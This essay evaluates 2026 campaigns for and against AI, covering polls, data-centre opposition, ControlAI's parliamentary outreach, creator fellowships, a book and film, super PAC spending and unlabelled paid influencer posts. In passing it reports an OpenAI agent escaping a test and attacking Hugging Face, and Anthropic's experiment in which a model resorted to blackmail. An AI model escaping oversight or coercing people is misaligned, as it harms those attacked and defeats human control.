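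Distrust of technology companies, or of the politicians allied with them, explains this best. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in 2024 Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies. Two years later, under a president who promotes AI and opposes slowing it down, Democrats' opinion of them had collapsed and Republicans' had improved. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. Warnings about superintelligence probably wouldn't have moved the two parties in opposite directions. Republicans' trust may not last, though. Gallup found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 percent in the past year.

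Incidents have changed survey results less than campaigners might expect. Stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots dominated coverage of AI in late August 2025. Between Pew's surveys in June 2025 and June 2026, concern rose by only three points among people aged 30 to 49, the group most likely to have children at home. The stories may have had an effect that faded before the second survey, or one that a general question about daily life doesn't capture. The wave of hacking in the autumn of 2026 came after the latest surveys by Pew and Gallup.

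Growing use of AI has had no clear effect on overall opinion. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 percent between April and November 2025, while Pew's measure of concern barely moved between June 2025 and June 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that use was rising while opinion worsened. Both trends occurring in a single year is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially since Pew found little change in concern.

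### Opposition to data centres

In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose a data centre in their area to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent were opposed, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, and 27 percent were in favour. Because feeling on this question is so strong, it is a good test of what people dislike.

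Some of the opposition to data centres would apply to any large industrial site. In the same survey, 53 percent of people opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, according to Fortune (2026), 18 points less than for a data centre. Gallup also mentioned AI in its question and offered no neutral answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found only 49 percent opposed to local data centres in a survey that ended the same month.

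The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition had reached 61 percent by the summer, up 12 points since the center asked the same question four months earlier. Majorities of both parties were opposed, and young adults were the most opposed.

The age pattern suggests that dislike of AI plays a part, because opposition was strongest in the group that has recently turned against AI. Ordinary resistance to construction should be strongest among older people, who are more likely to own homes, since homeowners have the most to lose from an ugly or noisy building. However, dislike of AI can't easily explain a 12-point rise in four months, because general attitudes hardly moved. In the spring, 65 percent of people thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many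 Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. In the summer, 68 percent did, a difference that Annenberg treats as no change.

Local costs, such as higher electricity bills, may be a more likely cause of the rise. Higher bills affect Republicans and Democrats alike, which is consistent with opposition in both parties, but this is only indirect evidence. To separate the two causes, a pollster could ask half the sample about a data centre for AI and the other half about an identical one for storing medical records. If opposition to both were equally strong, people would be objecting to the data centre itself rather than to its use for AI.

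None of this gives much support to Sacks's argument. Groups that warn of extinction have mostly campaigned about superintelligence, and fear of superintelligence gives people no reason to object more to a nearby data centre than to a distant one. If any campaigners are responsible for part of the 12 points, they are more likely to be local residents and the climate groups that joined them.

The Annenberg surveys are also discouraging for advocates who use data centres to interest people in AI more broadly. Over four months, opposition to data centres rose quickly, but demand for AI regulation did not. Four months is a short time, and two thirds of people already wanted more regulation, which left less room for an increase. But many of the new opponents may only want the data centre built in another county and have no wider demands of AI policy.

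## Case histories of campaigns to warn about AI and to promote it

Polls can't separate the effect of one campaign from that of everything else in the news, but campaigns leave records, such as signatures, ticket sales and filings with election authorities. An evaluator can use these records to ask the same questions about a group that warns about AI and one that promotes it: what it wanted, what it spent, what happened next, and whether that would have happened anyway.

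### ControlAI and the lawmakers

ControlAI wants an international ban on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its leaders describe their plan in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour). They argue that the government departments that negotiate treaties rarely take a bold position on their own, and respond instead to colleagues, news coverage, legislators and voters. ControlAI therefore tries to influence all four at once. It talks only about extinction, because it expects people who merely dislike AI to settle for half-measures. It considers it a failure if its staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons.

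ControlAI copies sales departments by breaking its aim into steps that staff can count. It first counts the lawmakers who sign its statement, then the public declarations about extinction or superintelligence by lawmakers it has briefed. The number of such declarations had reached 21 in Britain. Miotti and colleagues say that numbers this clear leave "no danger" that staff will fool themselves about their progress.

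But the number of signatories can rise without bringing a ban any closer. The British statement mentions extinction and calls superintelligence a threat to security, but it doesn't mention a ban. Its only request is that the government keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, so a Labour MP could sign it just to hold ministers to that promise.

ControlAI's results are still impressive for a small group. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists more than 110 British lawmakers backing its statement, two debates in the House of Lords and 14 videos made with creators, in little more than a year and with fewer than 15 staff. By May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it is among the fastest and cheapest. lgonza and a co-author disclose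 that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

Their comparison looks less favourable if it counts only members of the House of Commons. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament, and about half of the rest are in the Lords. Dividing lgonza's figures by the length of each campaign gives these rates:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
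|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI's advantage over Zero Hour comes from the Lords, where it recruited about 35 peers a year, compared with ten for Zero Hour. Peers don't face voters, so they risk less by signing, and ministers have less reason to worry about their signatures. However, the other three campaigns began with issues the public already knew. The Big Ask also wanted MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, a smaller commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. But Parliament did pass the law it campaigned for, the Climate Change Act of 2008.

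lgonza's figures also allow a rare comparison of two methods. About half of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. ControlAI's British subscribers, meanwhile, sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on emails, although they may also have helped staff to get meetings. The success rate of briefings is probably flattering, because lawmakers who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more open to the argument than those who refuse.

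ControlAI has had less success in Canada so far. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) reports briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, almost alone. More than 40 lawmakers now support the Canadian statement. Even if all of them signed because of a briefing, that is about three in ten of those briefed, though the statement has been public only since June.

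In September 2026 ControlAI's allies asked for much more. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek a global treaty. The government refused, and bills from backbenchers very rarely become law. ControlAI's claim to credit for the bill is unusually strong because it wrote the text, but the bill has so far changed nothing outside Parliament.

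The obvious alternative explanation for this support is the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) connects the British and American bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The incident can't explain the first 125 signatures, which came before it, or the amendment on emergency powers to shut down AI systems that Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help in March. But it may well explain why so many lawmakers were ready to call for an outright ban in September.

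ControlAI also has far less access to ministers than the industry does. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. But backbenchers can't negotiate a treaty, so ControlAI will eventually have to persuade ministers.

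### Whether warnings can start a race

Lawmakers who sign the same statement may want different things. Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign, for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat, but her definition of success also includes "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". A minister could meet the investment goal by paying British companies to build more powerful models.

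Critics of ControlAI fear a similar effect on a larger scale. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a forum discussion of the group's plan, one reader argues that warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader predicts that governments that hear AI is dangerous will conclude that it is powerful and race to build it. One of the plan's authors replies that the companies' founders were entrepreneurs and researchers who did what such people usually do, whereas democracies spread decisions among many people, which favours caution. He adds that a machine nobody can control would not give anyone power.

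That reply works only for politicians who believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A politician who thinks it would be powerful but hopes to control it has a reason to join the race to build it. This makes ControlAI's insistence on talking about extinction easier to understand, since a vaguer warning would probably produce more politicians who think this way. Berger's remarks don't show that the campaign has backfired, because wanting a national AI industry is different from wanting superintelligence. An evaluator could test whether it has by checking if signatories are more likely than similar colleagues to vote for public spending on advanced AI.

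ControlAI's estimate of its own chances was questioned in the same discussion. Miotti and colleagues think that $50 million a year would give them about a 10 percent chance of achieving a ban, and $500 million about 30 percent. They list six barriers. ControlAI has to grow very fast without losing its culture, and its cost estimates have to be right. It has to show that its approach works on a larger scale and keep raising money. Superintelligence has to become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries, and governments have to stay focused on the right danger. Finally, the ban has to include the major powers or be strong enough to deter them.

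For the overall chance to be 10 percent, ControlAI would need, on average, about a 68 percent chance of passing each barrier once it had passed the earlier ones. At 50 percent each, the overall chance would be 1.6 percent. The authors admit that their figures come "mostly by gut feeling", and they took the 10 percent out of the title after readers complained. One of them explained that he had considered the barriers one by one but distrusted multiplying their probabilities, because adding more steps always lowers the answer. It does, but the steps have to happen whether or not anyone lists them, as Weiss showed with her fifteen steps for job training.

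The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an episode of SciShow sponsored by ControlAI got 1.8 million views, compared with about 8,000 on ControlAI's own channel. This comparison understates how many people ControlAI reaches by itself, because Miotti and colleagues report about 200 million impressions (times its material appeared on a screen) in the United States. About 30,000 people in the United States and Britain have used its tools to contact lawmakers. Even if all of them had come from those impressions, that would be about one person for every 6,700 impressions.

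With $50 million, ControlAI would hope to increase its mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million. About 2 percent of the list now act on each request, so at that rate a request to 2 million people would produce around 40,000 messages. If these were spread evenly across the US House of Representatives, each member would get about 90. An office would notice 90 messages in a week, but judging by the British figures, winning a signature would take many more.

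### Two programmes for creators

The Frame Fellowship brought creators to the San Francisco area for eight weeks in early 2026 to learn to make content about AI. The creators included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 60 percent of what they posted had to concern AI's impact on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Frame's organisers estimate that 11 fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content with about 7 million views. They also report that 60 percent of the fellows later got funding, contracts or partnerships from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. This support shows that the groups liked the fellows' work, but it also gives those fellows a financial reason to please their sponsors.

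Plz Don't Kill Us followed in July. Nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue popular with people who worry about AI. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject, or leave. Aella, a popular online writer, and Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, founded it, and MIRI paid part of the cost. The fullest account is Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. Transformer's publisher runs a fellowship that trains journalists to cover AI, so it isn't a complete outsider.

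The founders wanted people who are good on camera to explain AI better than researchers do. They also wanted to help creators earn the trust of their own audiences, so they told the creators they didn't have to mention AI. And they hoped that some would become famous and help the cause later.

One of the organisers, who goes by keltan, hoped that the programme would do better than advertising in "views per dollar". ControlAI assumes that YouTube advertisements cost about $9 per thousand views. At that rate, the programme would need more than 11 million views for every $100,000 spent to do better. But this measure counts a view of a joke as much as a view of a video about superintelligence, and the most popular video on the programme's feed was a joke about a woman who had texted her ex-boyfriend.

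The measure can give a high score to work that does the opposite of what a funder wants. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, made a TikTok that corrected misinformation about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views, which would have cost about $54,000 as advertising. Social Change Lab had found that environmental damage made people most willing to act against AI, so the video may have calmed some viewers. That is good for anyone who wants the public to have accurate beliefs, but an evaluator who cares only about warning people might give the video a negative weight.

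The second aim will take longer to test. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers for her videos about hair, makeup and fashion, posted about the attack on Hugging Face during the programme or soon after. If she is still posting about AI next summer, when she no longer has a free room in Berkeley, the founders can claim to have changed what her audience hears.

Although nobody told the creators what to say about AI, they converged on one message. Fernandez said he would encourage a fellow to argue against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that made that argument. The fellows may have heard good arguments and accepted them. Selection and social influence may also explain the agreement, since Aella and Fernandez made nearly all the admissions decisions, most fellows had applied because of Aella, and Fernandez worried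 that fellows would agree with organisers they thought were cool. To separate these explanations, the organisers could have asked applicants about extinction before admitting anyone, chosen at random among those they liked equally, and asked all the applicants again in August.

The answer matters because viewers may mistake five creators saying the same thing for five independent judgements. That risk is also the serious part of the charge of astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous movement. The investor Marc Andreessen called the programme a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". One fellow conceded to Transformer that the programme fit the technical definition of astroturfing. Another replied that artists have always needed resources and succeed only if people connect with their work.

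Both fellows have a point. Money can help people express views they sincerely hold, and MIRI's funding is public knowledge. But someone who sees a 15-second clip on TikTok can't tell from it that the creator was funded, and may overestimate how many people have come to fear AI on their own. Disclosing the funding in each creator's profile would solve most of this problem.

A couple of weeks before Andreessen wrote this, his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had finished the New Media Fellowship, an eight-week programme for content creators in San Francisco. Training creators isn't astroturfing in itself, but the charge would apply to the firm if its fellows promoted its views without mentioning the connection. The same is true of Frame and Plz Don't Kill Us. The existence of such a programme, on either side, isn't evidence that it changed anyone's mind about AI.

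### Exaggeration to win views

Fernandez expected his programme to lower standards. In *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, he writes that reaching more people means accepting less careful arguments on average. He also writes that people who spread alarm have a poor record and so should be unusually reasonable. Among the best possible videos, he argues, a creator can reach more people only by reasoning less honestly. He thinks that either extreme is a mistake but that reasonable people can disagree about the right balance between them.

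He also distinguishes between features that get people to listen and features that make an argument seem stronger than it is. He thinks it is mostly fine if viewers click on a video because the presenter is attractive, but sad if they believe its claims for that reason. He won't tolerate deliberate deception and says he would eventually renounce a creator who kept misleading people through negligence.

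Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment became a hit after he put "murder" in the title. It is a hard case for this distinction because the title both attracted viewers and made a claim. Spartz says the claim had a basis in Anthropic's paper, which is a reasonable defence if the video explains how artificial the test was. However, many more people see a title than watch the video, and those who scrolled past learned only that an AI had something to do with murder. The title of another video that ControlAI supported, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", probably exaggerates what an email can achieve.

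Supporters of such titles can answer that a careful video doesn't inform people if they don't watch it, and the Spartz video had flopped under its accurate title. This argument justifies a vivid title more easily than a misleading one. Creators could try several titles at once to test whether they need the misleading one. They could also ask a sample of viewers a week later what happened in the experiment. If most think that a chatbot killed someone, the 10 million views did harm even by the standards of people who want to warn the public.

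### A book and a film

MIRI's best-known attempt to reach the public is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* presents the book and its publicity as evidence that MIRI can succeed at a kind of work it had never tried before. The book reached number seven on the New York Times list of print and electronic nonfiction and number eight among hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

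A place on that list shows that a book sold well compared with others that week, but not how many copies it sold. One reader of the announcement wondered what the ranking meant, because the book had few reviews on Amazon. Another thought the ranking would lead bookshops to order more copies. Neither the list nor the reviews show how many buyers finished the book, or how many were unconvinced before they opened it. Miotti and colleagues praise the book but point out that nobody can publish a book every week, which makes its success hard to repeat.

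The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* had a less specific aim. One of its directors, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and set out to understand the world his child would live in. Focus Features, which released the film, advertised it as being about the risks and potential of AI, which it called "the most urgent challenge facing humanity today".

The Numbers' *The AI Doc* records that the film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and earned $1.27 million in two weeks, half of it in the first weekend. At $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw it, or 135 per cinema. *An Inconvenient Truth* earned about $24 million in American cinemas in 2006, when tickets were cheaper. The trailer for *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April. The film's total audience must be larger than 106,000, because people could rent it from 14 April and stream it on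 Peacock from 15 May, according to When To Stream's *THE AI DOC* (2026).

These figures make it hard to measure the film's effect by comparing places near a cinema with places further away, as Jacobsen did for Gore's film. Even if one viewer in 40 had written to a politician, the rate Siliconversations achieved, each cinema would have produced only three or four extra letters from the area around it. Streaming then made the film available everywhere at once.

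The most promising sign of political influence involves Senator Bernie Sanders. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Sanders had earlier made a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who appears prominently in the film's trailer. So Sanders had met people who make the film's argument, and both the book and the film came out before his bill.

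The claim that they influenced Sanders passes what process tracing calls a hoop test, which means the evidence is consistent with the claim, but no evidence confirms it. Sanders may have made the video because he was already worried. The Global News headline ties the bill to concern about rogue agents, and ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices by the spring. MIRI, ControlAI, Palisade and the film-makers could therefore all claim some of the credit. Yudkowsky has written only that his words "plausibly had any effect whatsoever" on politicians, and that this amazed him.

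The book also features in the most serious accusation against people who warn about AI, that their rhetoric led to the Molotov attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. But one attack isn't enough to tell whether such rhetoric makes violence more common.

The accusation still deserves a better answer, because a message that persuades a million people to write letters and one person to attack somebody could do more harm than good. An experiment with a few thousand people would almost never detect an effect that rare. Fernandez was about to launch his programme when the attack happened, and he spent eight hours considering whether to abandon it. He went ahead because he thought people should know about a danger to their lives. He condemned the violence and said he would not tolerate incitement.

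That rule covers open incitement but not carelessness. At a protest in San Francisco that July, Transformer's reporter saw a poster made at Plz Don't Kill Us that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE". It presumably meant that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who build it. But three months after the attack on Altman's home, someone who saw only a photograph of the poster could take it for a threat. Campaigners can easily reduce this risk by keeping individuals out of their slogans and by giving frightened people something lawful to do. The same advice applies to the industry's supporters when they describe their opponents as enemies of the country.

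### Super PACs and the midterms

Supporters of AI spend far more on politics than campaigners who warn about it spend on videos. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules it thinks would hold back innovation, has raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. That is about a hundred times the annual cost of the Future of Life Institute's media accelerator.

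Some of the industry's money supports regulation. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which wants safety regulations and funds its own super PACs. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the use of its money for election spending. This condition is hard for outsiders to check because a restricted gift can free up other money and Public First Action doesn't have to disclose its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and wealthy individuals on both sides, and objects to all of it. It argues that companies that pay to shape their own regulation drown out everyone else, even when they ask for stricter rules.

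Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to oppose its critics and support its allies in both parties. This theory of change hardly involves public culture. It can work even if the public doesn't like AI, as long as candidates learn that opposing the industry could hurt their chances of winning.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that many never mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

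Voters can't weigh a candidate's position on AI if the people paying for the advertisement avoid mentioning it. Strategists could defend this as normal politics, since single-interest groups often run advertisements about whatever voters care about most, but it also reinforces partisan hostility on behalf of donors who don't seem to mind which party wins. ControlAI has been more consistent in asking lawmakers from every party to sign one statement, which may also make its support more durable. The Conservative Environment Network, one of the campaigns in lgonza's comparison, recruited from a single party and fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after that party lost the 2024 election.

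Public First Action's silence is harder to explain than Leading the Future's. Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, so advertisements for regulation ought to be popular. Its strategists, who had money to test messages, may have concluded that people agree with them but vote on other issues. If so, they share Wiblin's view that salience is the problem.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, as much as the annual budget ControlAI hopes for. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Sledge found that they then cut back sharply and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested races in the November general election. He and the experts he interviewed think they cut back because the industry realised how much the public had come to dislike AI and its data centres.

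This is plausible, but there are other reasons to spend in primaries. In a safe seat the primary decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it, so money has more effect. A donor who wants a grateful legislator may also prefer to back someone who is bound to win.

For the same reason, the committees' win rates in November are almost no evidence that their spending worked. If a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without it, about 19 will win even if its advertisements persuade no one. The Bores primary is no easier to interpret, because the effects of spending for and against a candidate partly cancel out.

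If this spending has an effect, it may be mainly on politicians the committees never mention. A state legislator who saw the industry spend money in New York might quietly drop a bill, and election records wouldn't show it. The bills against superintelligence that appeared in September suggest that not everyone was intimidated, but Sanders is unusually safe from electoral pressure, so it is hard to generalize from him. A better test would compare legislators who face a competitive primary with those who don't, counting the AI bills each group sponsored before and after Leading the Future was founded in August 2025.

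### Paid posts without labels

Other groups on the industry's side address the public directly. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* describes a campaign by the Innovation Council, which doesn't intend to name its donors. Build American AI, which has links to Brockman and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, doesn't disclose its donors either.

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced posts on X by more than 80 influencers. The posts linked to articles that mostly defended the industry's interests, such as selling Nvidia's chips to China, or attacked "AI doomers". Only three of at least two dozen campaigns promoted an article that was cautious about AI.

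Model Republic found the posts through their links, which usually sent people to a tracking address that identified the influencer and the campaign before taking them to the article. Several clues connect this address to Urban Legend, a company that pays influencers. Urban Legend's older links passed through the same address in 2021, and many of the newer links lead to pages whose URLs name the company as the source of the visitor. Its 2023 terms promise creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links invited others to become paid influencers through Urban Legend.

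This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts. The evidence that every influencer received money is weaker, since Model Republic mostly infers it, and the evidence about who the clients were is weaker still. Only one post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against the industry's conduct, so readers have a reason to check its work, and they can do so using the data it has published.

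The posts were not a single coordinated effort by "the AI industry", since one of their most common themes was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "woke". A group linked to OpenAI's president therefore appears to have hired the same company as people attacking OpenAI.

Model Republic's influencers are real people, unlike the automated accounts Wiblin complained about, but their posts can mislead politicians and journalists in the same way, by making a view look more popular among independent commentators than it is. Brodeur found that the messenger made little difference to whether people accepted an argument about AI, but the posts could still be harmful because they may also affect what people think others believe.

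Nobody outside Urban Legend knows whether the posts changed anyone's mind. If the company pays influencers by the click, it knows exactly how many people each one sent to each article, which is better information than most AI safety groups have about their own videos. Urban Legend's clients could find out more by surveying people who clicked, as YouTube does for advertisers.

ControlAI also pays influencers. Its sponsorship of SciShow is public, and it tells donors that some of its collaborations with creators are paid and others are free. But telling donors does not inform viewers, and both sides of the AI debate should meet the same standard of disclosure. An independent researcher could compare a hundred posts by creators that ControlAI, Frame or the Future of Life Institute has paid with a hundred posts that Urban Legend has tracked, counting how many mention the payment where an ordinary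 viewer would see it.
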